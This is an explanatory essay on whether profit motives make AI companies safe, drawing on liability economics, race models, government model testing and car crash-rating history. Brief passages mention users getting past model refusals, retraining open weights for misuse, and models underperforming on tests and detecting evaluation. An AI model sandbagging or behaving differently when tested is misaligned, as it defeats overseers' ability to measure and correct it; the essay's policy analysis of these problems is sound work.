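# Market Incentives for AI Safety and the Case for Government Testing

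## The claim that safety sells, and the reply to it

Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models earn money when people and businesses use them, and users tend to leave a product that harms or embarrasses them. Some executives, investors and officials conclude that AI companies will make their products safe without being told to. If this claim, the adoption argument, is true in all cases, governments have little reason to build their own testing capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, computing power, secure facilities and model access needed to test AI systems independently.

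Developers are firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train AI models. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on one of those models is a developer's customer. Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. "Safety" covers several different properties of these models. A safe model does what its user asks and takes no actions that nobody wanted, a property researchers call alignment. It also keeps a client's data confidential and refuses to help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Customers have far more reason to pay for some of these properties than for others.

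### The adoption argument

In September 2026, leaders of AI companies quarreled publicly over this argument. A researcher had just quit Anthropic, warning that AI could kill all humans by the end of the decade, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development and government regulation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports on a post in which he wrote, "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them." Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe* (Martin, 2026) also quotes Zuckerberg as saying that a lab that neglects alignment "will fall behind" and that a lab whose models cause harm faces "significant liability".

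Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Buyers can tell a safe AI product from an unsafe one.
2. Buyers care about the difference enough to act on it.
3. Buyers can switch to a safer product.
4. The sales that a developer would lose by being unsafe are worth more than the safety work costs.

The argument is strongest for agents sold to businesses. An agent that ignores instructions is a defective product, so making it more obedient also makes it more useful, and the developer needs no separate motive to do so. Business customers buy repeatedly, employ people to compare suppliers and answer to their own clients for mistakes. They can also switch suppliers. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, describes how Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, moved some of its office software to Anthropic's Claude models after finding them better with spreadsheets and slides.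 Kahn also provides the best evidence that safety itself attracts buyers. A Salesforce executive told him that clients in finance and health care had pushed Salesforce closer to Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure.

It is harder to say how much of Anthropic's growth came from safety. Kahn attributes Claude's success with business customers largely to its better performance at tasks they cared about, above all coding, and he says price will likely be a weakness once rival models catch up. In consumer markets, incentives may work against safety. Amodei told him that companies that depend on users' attention have an incentive to make their products addictive, and customers stay with addictive products.

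Other defenders of the industry make slightly different arguments. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, says companies don't have to choose between speed and safety. He considers safety an engineering problem, and says a company should pause when it loses confidence in a product and that new laws are unnecessary. Zuckerberg cites as evidence Meta's decision to delay its agent Muse over safety and security concerns without waiting for rivals to do the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI appeals more to the companies' character than to sales. He says the world should trust them to do the right thing "because it's the right thing", and that they would "slow down or stop" if safety could not keep well ahead of capabilities.

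Some investors also argue that safety sells. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, runs a fund that backs companies selling safety tools, including one that develops insurance standards for AI agents. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he points to cybersecurity, a $300 billion industry that lets the internet economy grow by giving customers reason to trust it. But he concedes that the gravest dangers, such as misaligned systems that threaten human survival, are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions" and require public investment.

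Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, thinks self-regulation can work if government takes part. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he argues that nobody will trust the six companies behind a September 2026 White House accord if they alone define safety, choose what to measure and judge the results.

### An early official version

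The US government used much the same reasoning when it set up its own testers. The Commerce Department founded its AI testing unit (the US center, for short) in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The unit was first called the AI Safety Institute, then CAISI from June 2025, and CAISSI from the fall of 2026. Nextgov's *NIST unveils strategic vision for AI safety work* (2024) quotes its founding strategy: "Safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation." The center's director, Elizabeth Kelly, put the sentence on a slide in June 2024, in a deck published with Tabassi (2024), in *AI Innovation Lab*. The first item in the plan that followed was a new government capability to test frontier models directly.

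So the center treated safety as good for sales and still wanted to do its own testing. In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), the transcript of a public conversation at a Washington research institute, the interviewer Gregory Allen agreed that safety sells. He said far fewer people would buy an electric car if it had a 10 percent chance of bursting into flames. He also asked Kelly why government needs in-house testers if companies already want to be safe because safety sells.

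She gave three reasons. First, the stakes are high and the technology moves fast. Second, federal agencies have expertise in cyber and biological threats, and protecting national security is a core government function. Third, laboratories, companies and nonprofits were all producing different standards, so somebody had to settle on the best one. The appeal to high stakes is the weakest because it supports careful testing by anyone, whereas the expertise in defense and intelligence agencies is a reason for the government in particular to do it.

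Kelly also implies another answer, that safety earns trust only if buyers can check for it. A car that catches fire is much clearer evidence of a safety problem than buyers usually get from an AI model.

### Five gaps

Critics of the adoption argument usually make several objections at once. It helps to separate them, because they call for different remedies.

*External harm*, which economists call a negative externality, is harm to people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. Someone who buys a cheap, deafening leaf blower can be happy with it even though the neighbors have to put up with the noise. Zuckerberg's sentence leaves out this kind of harm, since he speaks only of agents misaligned "with them", the users. An agent that does exactly what a thief wants is a good product for the thief, and the victims may never have bought anything from the developer, in which case they can't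 take their business elsewhere.

*Losses larger than the company can pay* weaken the threat of a lawsuit, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. Kahn thought that losing in court might have bankrupted the company, even though investors valued it at $183 billion at the time. A pandemic would cost far more than a copyright case. Developers have grown richer since and could pay more, but a company's share price would probably collapse just when victims sought compensation. Insurance helps only until the insurer runs out of money too.

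Buyers do not reward a company for quality they cannot observe. A diner can judge the soup but cannot see whether the cook keeps raw chicken away from the salad, so a restaurant under pressure will economize on hygiene before it economizes on the food's taste. Similarly, a business that uses an AI model every day soon notices invented facts and ignored instructions, but it has no comparable way to learn whether the model would help a stranger make a pathogen. Nor is this becoming easier to observe. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that newer models provide less information about how they reach their answers, and that companies' use of thousands of partly autonomous agents will make auditing extremely difficult.

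Safety work takes time, so a company that would rather be careful can lose customers to a rival that skips that work. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion scaling AI over five years, money that developers can recoup only by outpacing each other. OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing to sell shares to the public, at valuations that depend on a steady supply of better models.

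Anthropic has long answered this pressure with the idea of a "race to the top", in which one company's high standards push rivals to match them. Yank-Jacobs (2026) replies in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom* that a strong rival can also leave careful companies behind by putting speed ahead of safeguards. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said at Stanford that it is "really good for business to be safe", but also that it is uncomfortable to tell a customer to wait, according to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026). Altman and Elon Musk both applauded Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace. A company that could slow down alone without hurting its business would have less need for rivals to join it, although leaders in a race may have selfish reasons for wanting everyone else to slow down too.

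*Missing knowledge* is a different problem, because a company may want a safe product and still not know that its product is dangerous or how to fix it. A careful baker can unknowingly sell bread with traces of peanut in it if the flour mill also grinds nuts. Kelly told Allen that even some developers did not know why their models produced certain outputs, and that new capabilities kept surprising them. Some of the relevant knowledge is also secret. Anthropic (2024) wrote in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* that certain national security questions about its models involve classified information, so only certain governments can evaluate them properly.

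External harm, unpayable losses, hidden quality and the race against rivals all weaken a company's motive, because it might know the safer course and find it unprofitable. Missing knowledge would limit its ability to act safely even if every executive were sincere. For example, even if Altman fully means his promise to slow down or stop, OpenAI would still have to measure safety well enough to notice that it had fallen behind.

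### Who can test a model

In a pre-deployment test, testers get access to a finished or nearly finished model before its developer releases it to customers. They set it tasks in a field where mistakes or misuse would be serious, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. They compare its performance with that of earlier models or human experts, then tell the developer what they found while there is still time to make changes. Anthropic's 2024 proposal had two stages. The first would be a fast automated screen, tuned to raise false alarms rather than miss a danger. Experts would then examine any flagged model more slowly.

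The developer is one of three kinds of tester that can do this work. It knows its model best and can examine it at every stage of training, but it also has a product to sell. Anthropic said in 2024 that its own testing was insufficient because it relied on the decisions of a single private company.

A private evaluator is a body outside government, such as the nonprofit METR or Apollo Research, that tests a developer's models or safety claims. Universities and contractors can also do this work, and Anthropic had already hired one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, to build tests. The obvious model is the accounting firm that audits a company's books. Mills describes a "trust gap", since some evaluators have close ties to the industry and draw on the same pool of funders. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment.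 Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the idea to an essay by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who modeled it on the US brokerage industry's self-regulator.

Government testers, such as the US center and the UK AI Security Institute, sell no models, can draw on classified knowledge, and can ask questions that would not occur to a company. Nguyen expects developers left to themselves to measure whether AI can improve itself, how capable it is in cyber, biology and chemistry, and how controllable it is. National security officials would also want to know whether it can produce classified insights. The standard objection is that officials will be slower, more political or less skilled than the companies. The US center began well on skill, at least, because its first head of safety, Paul Christiano, helped invent the method of training models on human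 feedback that the whole industry adopted.

### Why testers want the safeguards off

Developers use refusals, filters and monitoring to stop their models from giving dangerous help. These safeguards make testing harder. If a model refuses to explain how to attack a power grid, the tester can't tell whether it could do so without the safeguards. This matters because safeguards fail. Users find wordings that get past refusals, and when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can retrain the model for misuse. Anthropic called such retraining relatively easy.

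Testing a model without safeguards gives an estimate of what it could do in the wrong hands, and testing it again with them on shows how much protection they add. NIST said in May 2026 that developers frequently give the US center models with reduced or removed safeguards. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. New agreements that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provided for testing in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Outsiders cannot cleanly remove a closed model's safeguards without the developer's help, so this kind of test depends on either the developer's goodwill or a law.

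### Testing and regulation

Testing produces information, whereas regulation can block a release. Kelly was firm that the US center was "not a regulatory organization", while the European Union's AI Office both studies models and enforces the EU's AI Act. Allen illustrated the difference with a hypothetical safety score out of ten. Regulators set the pass mark, so Europe might insist on a ten and the United States accept a five, but both need to agree on what a five is, which is a matter of testing.

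Huang's opposition to new laws is therefore not an objection to government testing, at least while developers hand over their models voluntarily. Test results can even strengthen the adoption argument. In Allen's example, a bank's technology chief reads the US center's guidance and asks a supplier to show that it follows it, which gives the bank some insight into the supplier's practices. Tests can also alert a sincere developer to a danger it had missed. They do much less to prevent harm to third parties, because a developer that learns its model is very good at hacking may still find it profitable to release, and a tester without legal powers can only report the finding.

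## What profit alone leads companies to spend on safety

A company that cares only about profit will buy a safety measure if the measure saves more than it costs. Economists have long studied this calculation for drivers, factories and power plants. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), Nikita Tsoy, a researcher at the institute INSAIT in Sofia, applies it to the businesses that sell and use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Tsoy in effect writes part of the adoption argument as equations, which makes it easier to see where the argument works and what it leaves out.

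### One provider and its customers

In Tsoy's model, a single provider trains an AI model that several competing businesses pay to use. His example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot lowers the agencies' costs, but it might give someone bad legal advice about canceling a booking, and the agency would then lose goodwill or pay a fine. The provider suffers neither loss, so its only reason to care about safety is that agencies will pay more for a model that causes them less trouble.

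The provider first decides how much safety training to give its model. Each agency then negotiates a fee, decides how much safety training to add, and finally decides how much to sell. Everyone maximizes their own profit and anticipates what the others will do next.

An agency's cost of supplying one unit, such as a booking, is

c = a + b/(n_eff)^β, where n_eff = k + (n + 1)^ρ

Here *c* is the cost per booking, and *a* is what that cost would be with a perfectly trained model, including the cost of any accidents that further training could not prevent. The term *b* is the extra accident cost when the model has only its original safety training. The provider collects *n* new training examples and the agency collects *k*, which together give an effective total, *n_eff*. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly accidents become rarer as examples are added. The exponent ρ (rho), between 0 and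 1, measures how well the provider's examples carry over to the agency's own line of work. The 1 stands for the safety the model had at the start.

For illustration, suppose *b* is $1 and both exponents are 0.5. If the provider collects 9,999 examples, they count for as much as 100 of the agency's own, because the square root of 10,000 is 100. Accidents then cost 10 cents a booking. If the agency adds 300 examples, the effective total is 400 and accidents cost 5 cents. To halve the cost again, it would need an effective total of 1,600. Each improvement is more expensive than the last, so the agency stops when one more example would cost as much as it saves.

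That stopping point is a target for the effective total, and Tsoy derives it as (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)). Here λ (lambda) is the price of one of the agency's examples, and *A* measures how much the agency's profit falls when its cost per booking rises. The target is higher when accidents cost more or the market is bigger, and lower when data are more expensive.

Competition between the agencies generally pushes the target above the level that would maximize the whole industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking customers from rivals. The agency gains from taking those customers, but the industry as a whole does not. With five agencies, moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β still at 0.5, his formulas give a target about 76 percent higher than the five would choose if they pooled their profits. That target is still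 about 5 percent below the level that would be best if consumers' benefit from the service were also counted.

More competitors do not always mean safer products. In the same example, going from two agencies to five lowers each agency's target by about 22 percent, because each one sells less and so gains less from a cheaper booking. The provider does more training, because it can charge every agency for the same work. With enough agencies, the provider may do so much training that the agencies do none.

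The provider may still spend too little, because it pays for its training before it negotiates the fees and each agency keeps part of the savings. Suppose that the two sides have equal bargaining power, the provider charges a flat subscription, and the agencies still do some training themselves. With ρ at 0.5, the provider collects about a quarter as many examples as would be best for the industry. As a group, the agencies would gladly pay it to collect more, but each one negotiates alone. As long as the agencies keep training, the shortfall mostly wastes money because they make up for it at greater expense, but nobody does so once they rely on the provider for everything.

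### Minimum safety rules in the model

Tsoy finds that minimum safety rules raise total safety spending or leave it unchanged. If the agencies are already aiming for an effective total of 400, a rule requiring 300 has no effect. A rule requiring 500 makes them collect more, and the provider does not respond by doing less.

Requiring the provider to collect more examples does not always make the chatbots safer. If the government makes it collect 39,999 examples instead of 9,999, its contribution doubles from 100 to 200, but the agencies cut theirs from 300 to 200, so the chatbots are as safe as before. They become safer only when the provider's contribution passes 400, which takes about 160,000 examples. A moderate rule can still be worthwhile because the provider does once the work that every agency would otherwise do separately.

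Very strict rules reduce profits, so the agencies may give up on the provider's model or the provider may leave the market. Tsoy notes that weak rules could lower safety in an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, which had one provider and one business, but that they don't in his. His results assume that audits always work and that fines are large enough to make companies comply, so his model can't represent the slow or unskilled government tester that critics worry about.

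Tsoy limits his model to everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks. Accidents in the model rise in proportion to use and fall smoothly with training, which is a fair description of bad advice about bookings but not of a single disaster. Accidents also hurt the company responsible, through its reputation or through fines. Tsoy's measure of market welfare adds consumers' benefit to profits but leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. The adoption argument holds up well in this setting because a business that pays for its chatbot's mistakes wants fewer of them, and the fee it pays the provider passes on some of that incentive.

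### An accident bigger than the company

Suppose that an AI model has a 0.5 percent chance of causing an accident that would cost society $50 billion. The developer can lose at most $10 billion, because that is all it has. Spending $100 million on safeguards would halve the chance, to 0.25 percent.

Society would gain an average of $125 million (0.25 percent of $50 billion) from safeguards that cost $100 million, so they are worth buying. But they would reduce the company's own expected loss by only $25 million (0.25 percent of $10 billion), so the company does not buy them. This can happen even if nobody is careless and the company knows the odds perfectly.

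The company would buy the safeguards if it had more than $40 billion to lose. With $45 billion at stake, for example, they would save it $112.5 million on average. But a worse accident gives the company no extra reason to act. If the harm were $500 billion, the safeguards would be worth $1.25 billion to society and still only $25 million to the company.

The richest developers are worth far more than $40 billion, so they would buy these safeguards, at least if they were still worth that much after news of the accident. But if the accident were a pandemic that cost trillions of dollars, they would be in the same position as the smaller company.

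*The Judgment Proof Problem*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1986), works out the general theory. Lawyers call people or companies "judgment proof" if they can't pay all that a court might order them to. Shavell points out that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. One consequence he identifies is that an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, although it would never build the plant if it had to bear the whole risk. Another is that the utility might spend too little on running the plant safely. An AI developer likewise decides both whether to release a dangerous model and how carefully to guard it.

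Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. Shavell shows that the negligence rule gives a company with limited assets more reason to take care, because proper care frees it from liability. In the example, suppose that lawsuits are the only threat and that courts count the $100 million of safeguards as proper care. A company then expects to lose 0.5 percent of its assets to lawsuits if it skips the safeguards and nothing if it buys them. It will buy them if it has more than $20 billion, which is half the amount needed under strict liability but still more than a company with $10 billion has.

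Even these figures assume that the victims can find the company and sue it successfully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, describes a market failure in which companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. One of its examples of external harm is an AI system that makes sexual images of people without their consent.

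If victims could prove the developer's role in only one accident out of four, its gain from the safeguards would fall from $25 million to about $6 million. Shavell's encyclopedia entry *liability for accidents* (2008) says that courts should quadruple the damages when injurers pay for only one accident in four. But multiplying damages has no effect on a company that already stands to lose everything.

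### Racing against rivals

Safeguards also take time. Suppose the $100 million measure delays the release by a month and the company loses $50 million in profit to a rival, bringing the full cost to $150 million. Even a company rich enough to pay for the whole $50 billion accident would refuse, because the measure would save it only $125 million on average. Society would still want the safeguards, provided the rival's model is no more dangerous, because the customers who switched still have an AI model to use and the $50 million in profit goes to the rival instead of being lost.

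Bengio and colleagues list this competitive pressure as a market failure and say there is limited evidence on how well the industry's voluntary safety measures work over the long term. Governments face a similar pressure when they see AI as a contest between countries. This complicates the case for public testing, since a government that fears falling behind may not want its testers to slow anyone down.

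Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled an extreme race with a single winner. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu), and each team picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the project succeeds. If it fails, the resulting disaster is equally bad for every team.

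Another number, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows its own skill or its rivals', each sets its safety level at the maximum skill, μ, divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, or at 1 if that is lower. When μ and enmity are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. If there are two teams and enmity falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety.

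More teams can also make the race safer when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Only the weaker teams then cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With enmity at 0.5 and a maximum skill of 5, the formulas give a 3 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. With a maximum skill of 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance from about 56 percent to 72 percent.

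Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race is safest when no team knows how capable anyone is. A government that publishes detailed comparisons of AI models could therefore make a close race more dangerous. However, the teams in this model know exactly how much risk each shortcut adds. Testing is useful largely because real developers don't know this.

The race in the model is dangerous because coming first is so valuable. When Tsoy extends his own model to several providers, competition lowers fees but leaves safety spending unchanged, because no provider gains anything by being early. It therefore matters how much companies really gain by being first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield discuss this in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written when all three were at OpenAI. An early company can win customers who then find it costly to switch, and can hire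 scarce researchers before others do. But a later company can copy the leader's research and learn what the market wants, and some studies find that latecomers often do better. The three assume that the leader has at least a moderate advantage, and they describe their analysis as a study of more pessimistic scenarios.

They also doubt that AI development has a finish line. Companies may instead keep racing to stay ahead, in which case the pressure to sacrifice safety for speed is greatest when competitors are close together. A company with a large lead has less to gain from doing so.

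Competition has a better effect on safety when the premises of the adoption argument hold and a company has a reputation to protect because it expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years. The previous year's edition of Bengio's report, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), says that companies tend to underinvest in safety in highly competitive markets where the first unit is expensive to produce, further units are cheap and a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. But it adds that the damage to trust from a risky release could be a stronger incentive than short-term competition.

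Many developers might prefer to be careful if they knew that the others would be too. Askell and colleagues say that such cooperation is more likely when companies trust each other, all gain a lot from mutual care, and all lose a lot without it. It also helps if a company risks little by being careful alone and gains little by being careless while the others are careful. Outside testers could help with trust, because a developer would not have to rely on a rival's own account of what it has done. One strategy Askell and colleagues recommend is to open more of AI development to appropriate oversight.

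The same three authors doubt that real companies care only about profit. They assume it to study a bad case, since employees' and founders' other motives usually favor safety. They also warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling. The company with $10 billion might buy the safeguards anyway because its staff would be horrified by the accident. That would be welcome, but the company would not be doing it because safety sells.

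Racing can also reduce the testing that would reveal a danger. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models a company that at first funds new tests generously, then cuts back as competition grows. The early tests stay accurate for a while. Then the AI models become more dangerous than anything the tests were built to detect, and the estimates of danger suddenly become far too low. The simulation assumes this decline in spending, based on earlier work on technology races, so it does not prove that developers will behave this way. It shows how a good record of testing could mislead people just before the testing fails. The simulation also suggests that a government that waits has to build more tests in less time and knows less about how fast the danger is growing.

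### Courts and insurers as alternatives

Someone could accept all of this and still see no need for government testers. The law could make developers pay for the harm they cause and require them to carry insurance. Insurers would then insist on safe models because their own money would be at risk, and officials would not have to predict which dangers matter.

Liability has advantages over regulation. Victims usually know that something has harmed them, so the state doesn't have to look for the harm. Most of the expense also arises only after an accident, whereas inspectors cost money every year. But Shavell's encyclopedia entry cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

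In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Shavell named four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run. For a travel agency's chatbot, all four favor liability. The agency knows its business better than any official, it can afford a refund, and the customer knows whom to sue. For an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, the developer may be unable to pay, and the victims may never learn which model the attackers used. Knowledge is divided between the developer, which understands its model, and intelligence agencies, which understand the attackers. Shavell concluded that activities that seriously endanger health or the environment should be regulated directly. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety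 Regulation* (1984), Shavell added that regulators also lack perfect information, so using both methods is generally better than using either alone.

The law on AI accidents is also unsettled. Bengio and colleagues write that responsibility is divided among the developer, the business that builds an application, the one that deploys it and the user, and that harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice. Tsoy's results suggest this division matters less for everyday errors. If the law only moves part of an existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and safety spending stays the same. The division matters more in a catastrophe, when some of those companies may be unable to pay.

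Courts that apply a negligence rule need to know how much care was appropriate and how much the company took. Under strict liability, they need to observe only the harm, but a company with limited assets has less incentive to take care than it would under negligence. Negligence therefore works better for such companies, but it requires someone to measure safety. A judge can't determine without test results whether $100 million of safeguards halves the chance of a disaster or does nothing.

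Compulsory insurance addresses the problem of limited assets more completely. Suppose the company with $10 billion must insure against the full $50 billion, and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss. The premium is 0.5 percent of $50 billion, or $250 million, without the safeguards and $125 million with them. Spending $100 million on the safeguards now saves the company $125 million, so it buys them.

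This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguards are effective. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way, so spending on safety doesn't save the company any money on insurance. The company is then less careful than it would be without insurance, when it would have its own $10 billion to protect. Shavell proved that, in general, compulsory full coverage leads companies to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe it and none if they can't. He expected insurers to be good at monitoring equipment whose installation they can check cheaply, but bad at monitoring behavior, such as how thoroughly a nuclear plant trains its operators. Most AI safety work seems closer to operator training. An insurer can confirm that a developer has installed a filter, but it is much harder to know whether the filter will stop a determined attacker.

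In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout makes the best case for insurance. He takes nuclear power as his precedent and proposes that developers of frontier models be liable for catastrophes whether or not they were at fault. Liability would be capped and fall on the developer alone, and insurance would be compulsory. He expects insurers to act partly as regulators by modeling the risks, monitoring developers and advising them on how to prevent losses. He also expects them to lobby for stricter regulation, and says insurance is not a substitute for it. The cap makes the liability easier to insure, but losses above the cap give the developer no extra reason to take care.

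Insurers can price ordinary AI accidents much more easily than unprecedented disasters. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far. If chatbots give thousands of customers bad advice, an insurer can learn from the claims which chatbots are risky and set its prices accordingly. An AI-assisted pandemic has never happened, so an insurer would have no claims to learn from and would have to estimate the risk from tests of what the models can do and how well their safeguards hold.

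Private evaluators could run some of those tests for a fee. But if one insurer pays for a good test, other insurers, courts and customers can use the result without paying, so each insurer would prefer that someone else pay. Governments already have the classified knowledge that some tests need, and they can pay for a test once and publish what they are able to for every court and insurer to use.

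Government testers would face the same scientific difficulties as everyone else. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release often fail to predict how a model will behave in real use. In some experiments, models have also scored below their true ability, and they increasingly detect when they are being tested. A misleading government test would lead every insurer that relied on it to charge the wrong premium. These problems are a reason to have several testers and to keep improving the tests, but they do not favor courts or insurers over public testers, because all of them would depend on the same measurements.

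## Cars and aircraft: what buyers rewarded and what public testers added

Until 1966, American carmakers were largely free to make cars only as safe as their customers demanded. Then the federal government set minimum standards, and later both the government and the insurance industry began crash-testing new cars and publishing the results. The car industry therefore has a long record of how companies behaved before and after outside testing began.

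In 1956 Ford advertised its Lifeguard safety package and offered seat belts for an extra $9. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026) says the campaign gave Ford no edge over its rivals. Henry Ford II reportedly complained that his executive Robert McNamara "is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." Carmakers generally believed that safety doesn't sell. One campaign is weak evidence for that belief, since people also choose a car for its looks, engine and price. Buyers in 1956 also had no good way to check whether a Ford would protect a family better than a Chevrolet.

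Three years later Volvo made three-point belts, which cross both the lap and the chest, standard in its cars and let other companies use the design. Arbel, a law professor who wants governments to reward AI companies for safety work, says Volvo benefited because it became one of the world's best-known car brands, but he gives no sales figures. The belt is also an odd example of the profit motive, because Volvo could no longer charge extra for it once rivals installed the same design. The adoption argument is therefore a better explanation of why Volvo developed the belt than of why it shared it.

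Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the car industry, and the Chevrolet Corvair in particular. The resulting uproar led to new federal safety agencies, as ABC 17 News recounts, and by 1968 the government required seat belts in new cars. The 1966 safety act let officials set minimum standards and required carmakers to certify that they met them. *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that these standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 through 2019. That estimate may be too high, because NHTSA was evaluating standards it writes itself, and Volvo at least would have installed belts anyway. But NHTSA puts the benefits at $17.3 trillion and the costs at roughly $1 trillion, so the rules would have been worthwhile even if the true benefits were a tenth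 as large.

Seat belts also show that people don't always use safety equipment, even when it is free. Drivers with belts in their cars often left them unfastened, and in 1984 New York became the first state to require people to wear them.

### What buyers did with crash ratings

Minimum standards don't help a buyer choose between two legal cars. In the late 1970s NHTSA started the New Car Assessment Program. It crashed new models into a rigid wall at 35 miles per hour, 5 miles per hour faster than the compulsory test, and published the results. Carmakers could still sell a car that did badly. The Consumer Federation of America's *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program* (2019) says that simply publishing the results finally got manufacturers to compete on safety.

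It was not obvious that crashing cars into a wall would predict how safe they were on the road. Death rates alone can't answer the question, because reckless people are drawn to certain cars. Kahane (1994), in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*, avoided this problem by studying only head-on crashes between two cars, since once the cars collide, which driver was more careful hardly affects who survives. He found 396 fatal crashes in which both drivers wore belts and the government had tested both models, or very similar ones. He then calculated how many deaths to expect on each side, given the cars' weights and the drivers' ages and sexes.

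In 125 of these crashes, for example, one car had exposed the test dummy's chest to a deceleration of more than 56 times the force of gravity and the other had not. Kahane expected 68.2 deaths among drivers of the cars with the worse chest result, and 80 died. He expected 77.6 deaths among drivers of the better cars, and 74 died. The risk of death was therefore about 19 percent lower in the better cars. When he combined the measurements for the head, chest and legs, the difference was 20 to 25 percent, so the ratings did reflect real differences in the risk of death. Cars also became safer as their scores improved during the 1980s, but Kahane could not say how much of that improvement the ratings had caused.

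Sales are just as hard to interpret, because a car with a good rating may sell well for other reasons. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race*, separated the effect of the rating from that of the car by studying the "top safety pick" award from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by American insurers. IIHS changes the award's requirements from year to year, so a car can win or lose it without any change in its crash results. Using new-car registrations in Texas from 2014 to 2019, Duong and Scott compared models while holding their individual test results constant. They found that the award raised a model's sales by about 11 percent, which would take an average model from 0.6 percent of the market to about 0.66 percent. Part of the effect probably comes from dealers and manufacturers advertising the award, but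 that advertising also depends on the award being given.

An extra 11 percent matters to a carmaker. A NHTSA official told WardsAuto that the government's ratings were not a mandate but were "a selling point", and the magazine described DaimlerChrysler engineers rushing to make late changes to a 2001 minivan to raise its side-impact score. But buyers have not always responded so clearly. NBC's *Dateline* broadcasts of IIHS crash tests had no detectable effect on carmakers' market shares or stock prices.

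*Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives* (2014) finds that newer designs did no better than older ones among models designed before IIHS began its frontal tests in 1995, but that results steadily improved among models designed afterwards. Deaths in head-on crashes followed the same pattern. If carmakers had already been providing as much safety as informed buyers would want, the new public tests should have changed nothing. Because carmakers knew when the tests would start and could time their redesigns accordingly, the analysis relied on when each model would normally have been due for a redesign. By the paper's estimate, the improvement in later designs reduced driver deaths in head-on crashes by 10 percent between 1991 and 2011, a fifth of the total fall.

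Buyers do pay for safety, but they paid more reliably after someone outside the industry had measured it. This supports the adoption argument's claim about motives but undermines the idea that companies need no outside testers.

### The insurers' tests, and cars built to pass them

Outside testers can also be private organizations. Three insurance associations founded IIHS in 1959. Insurers pay for many of the injuries in car crashes, so they gain from safer cars whoever makes them, and they don't sell cars themselves.

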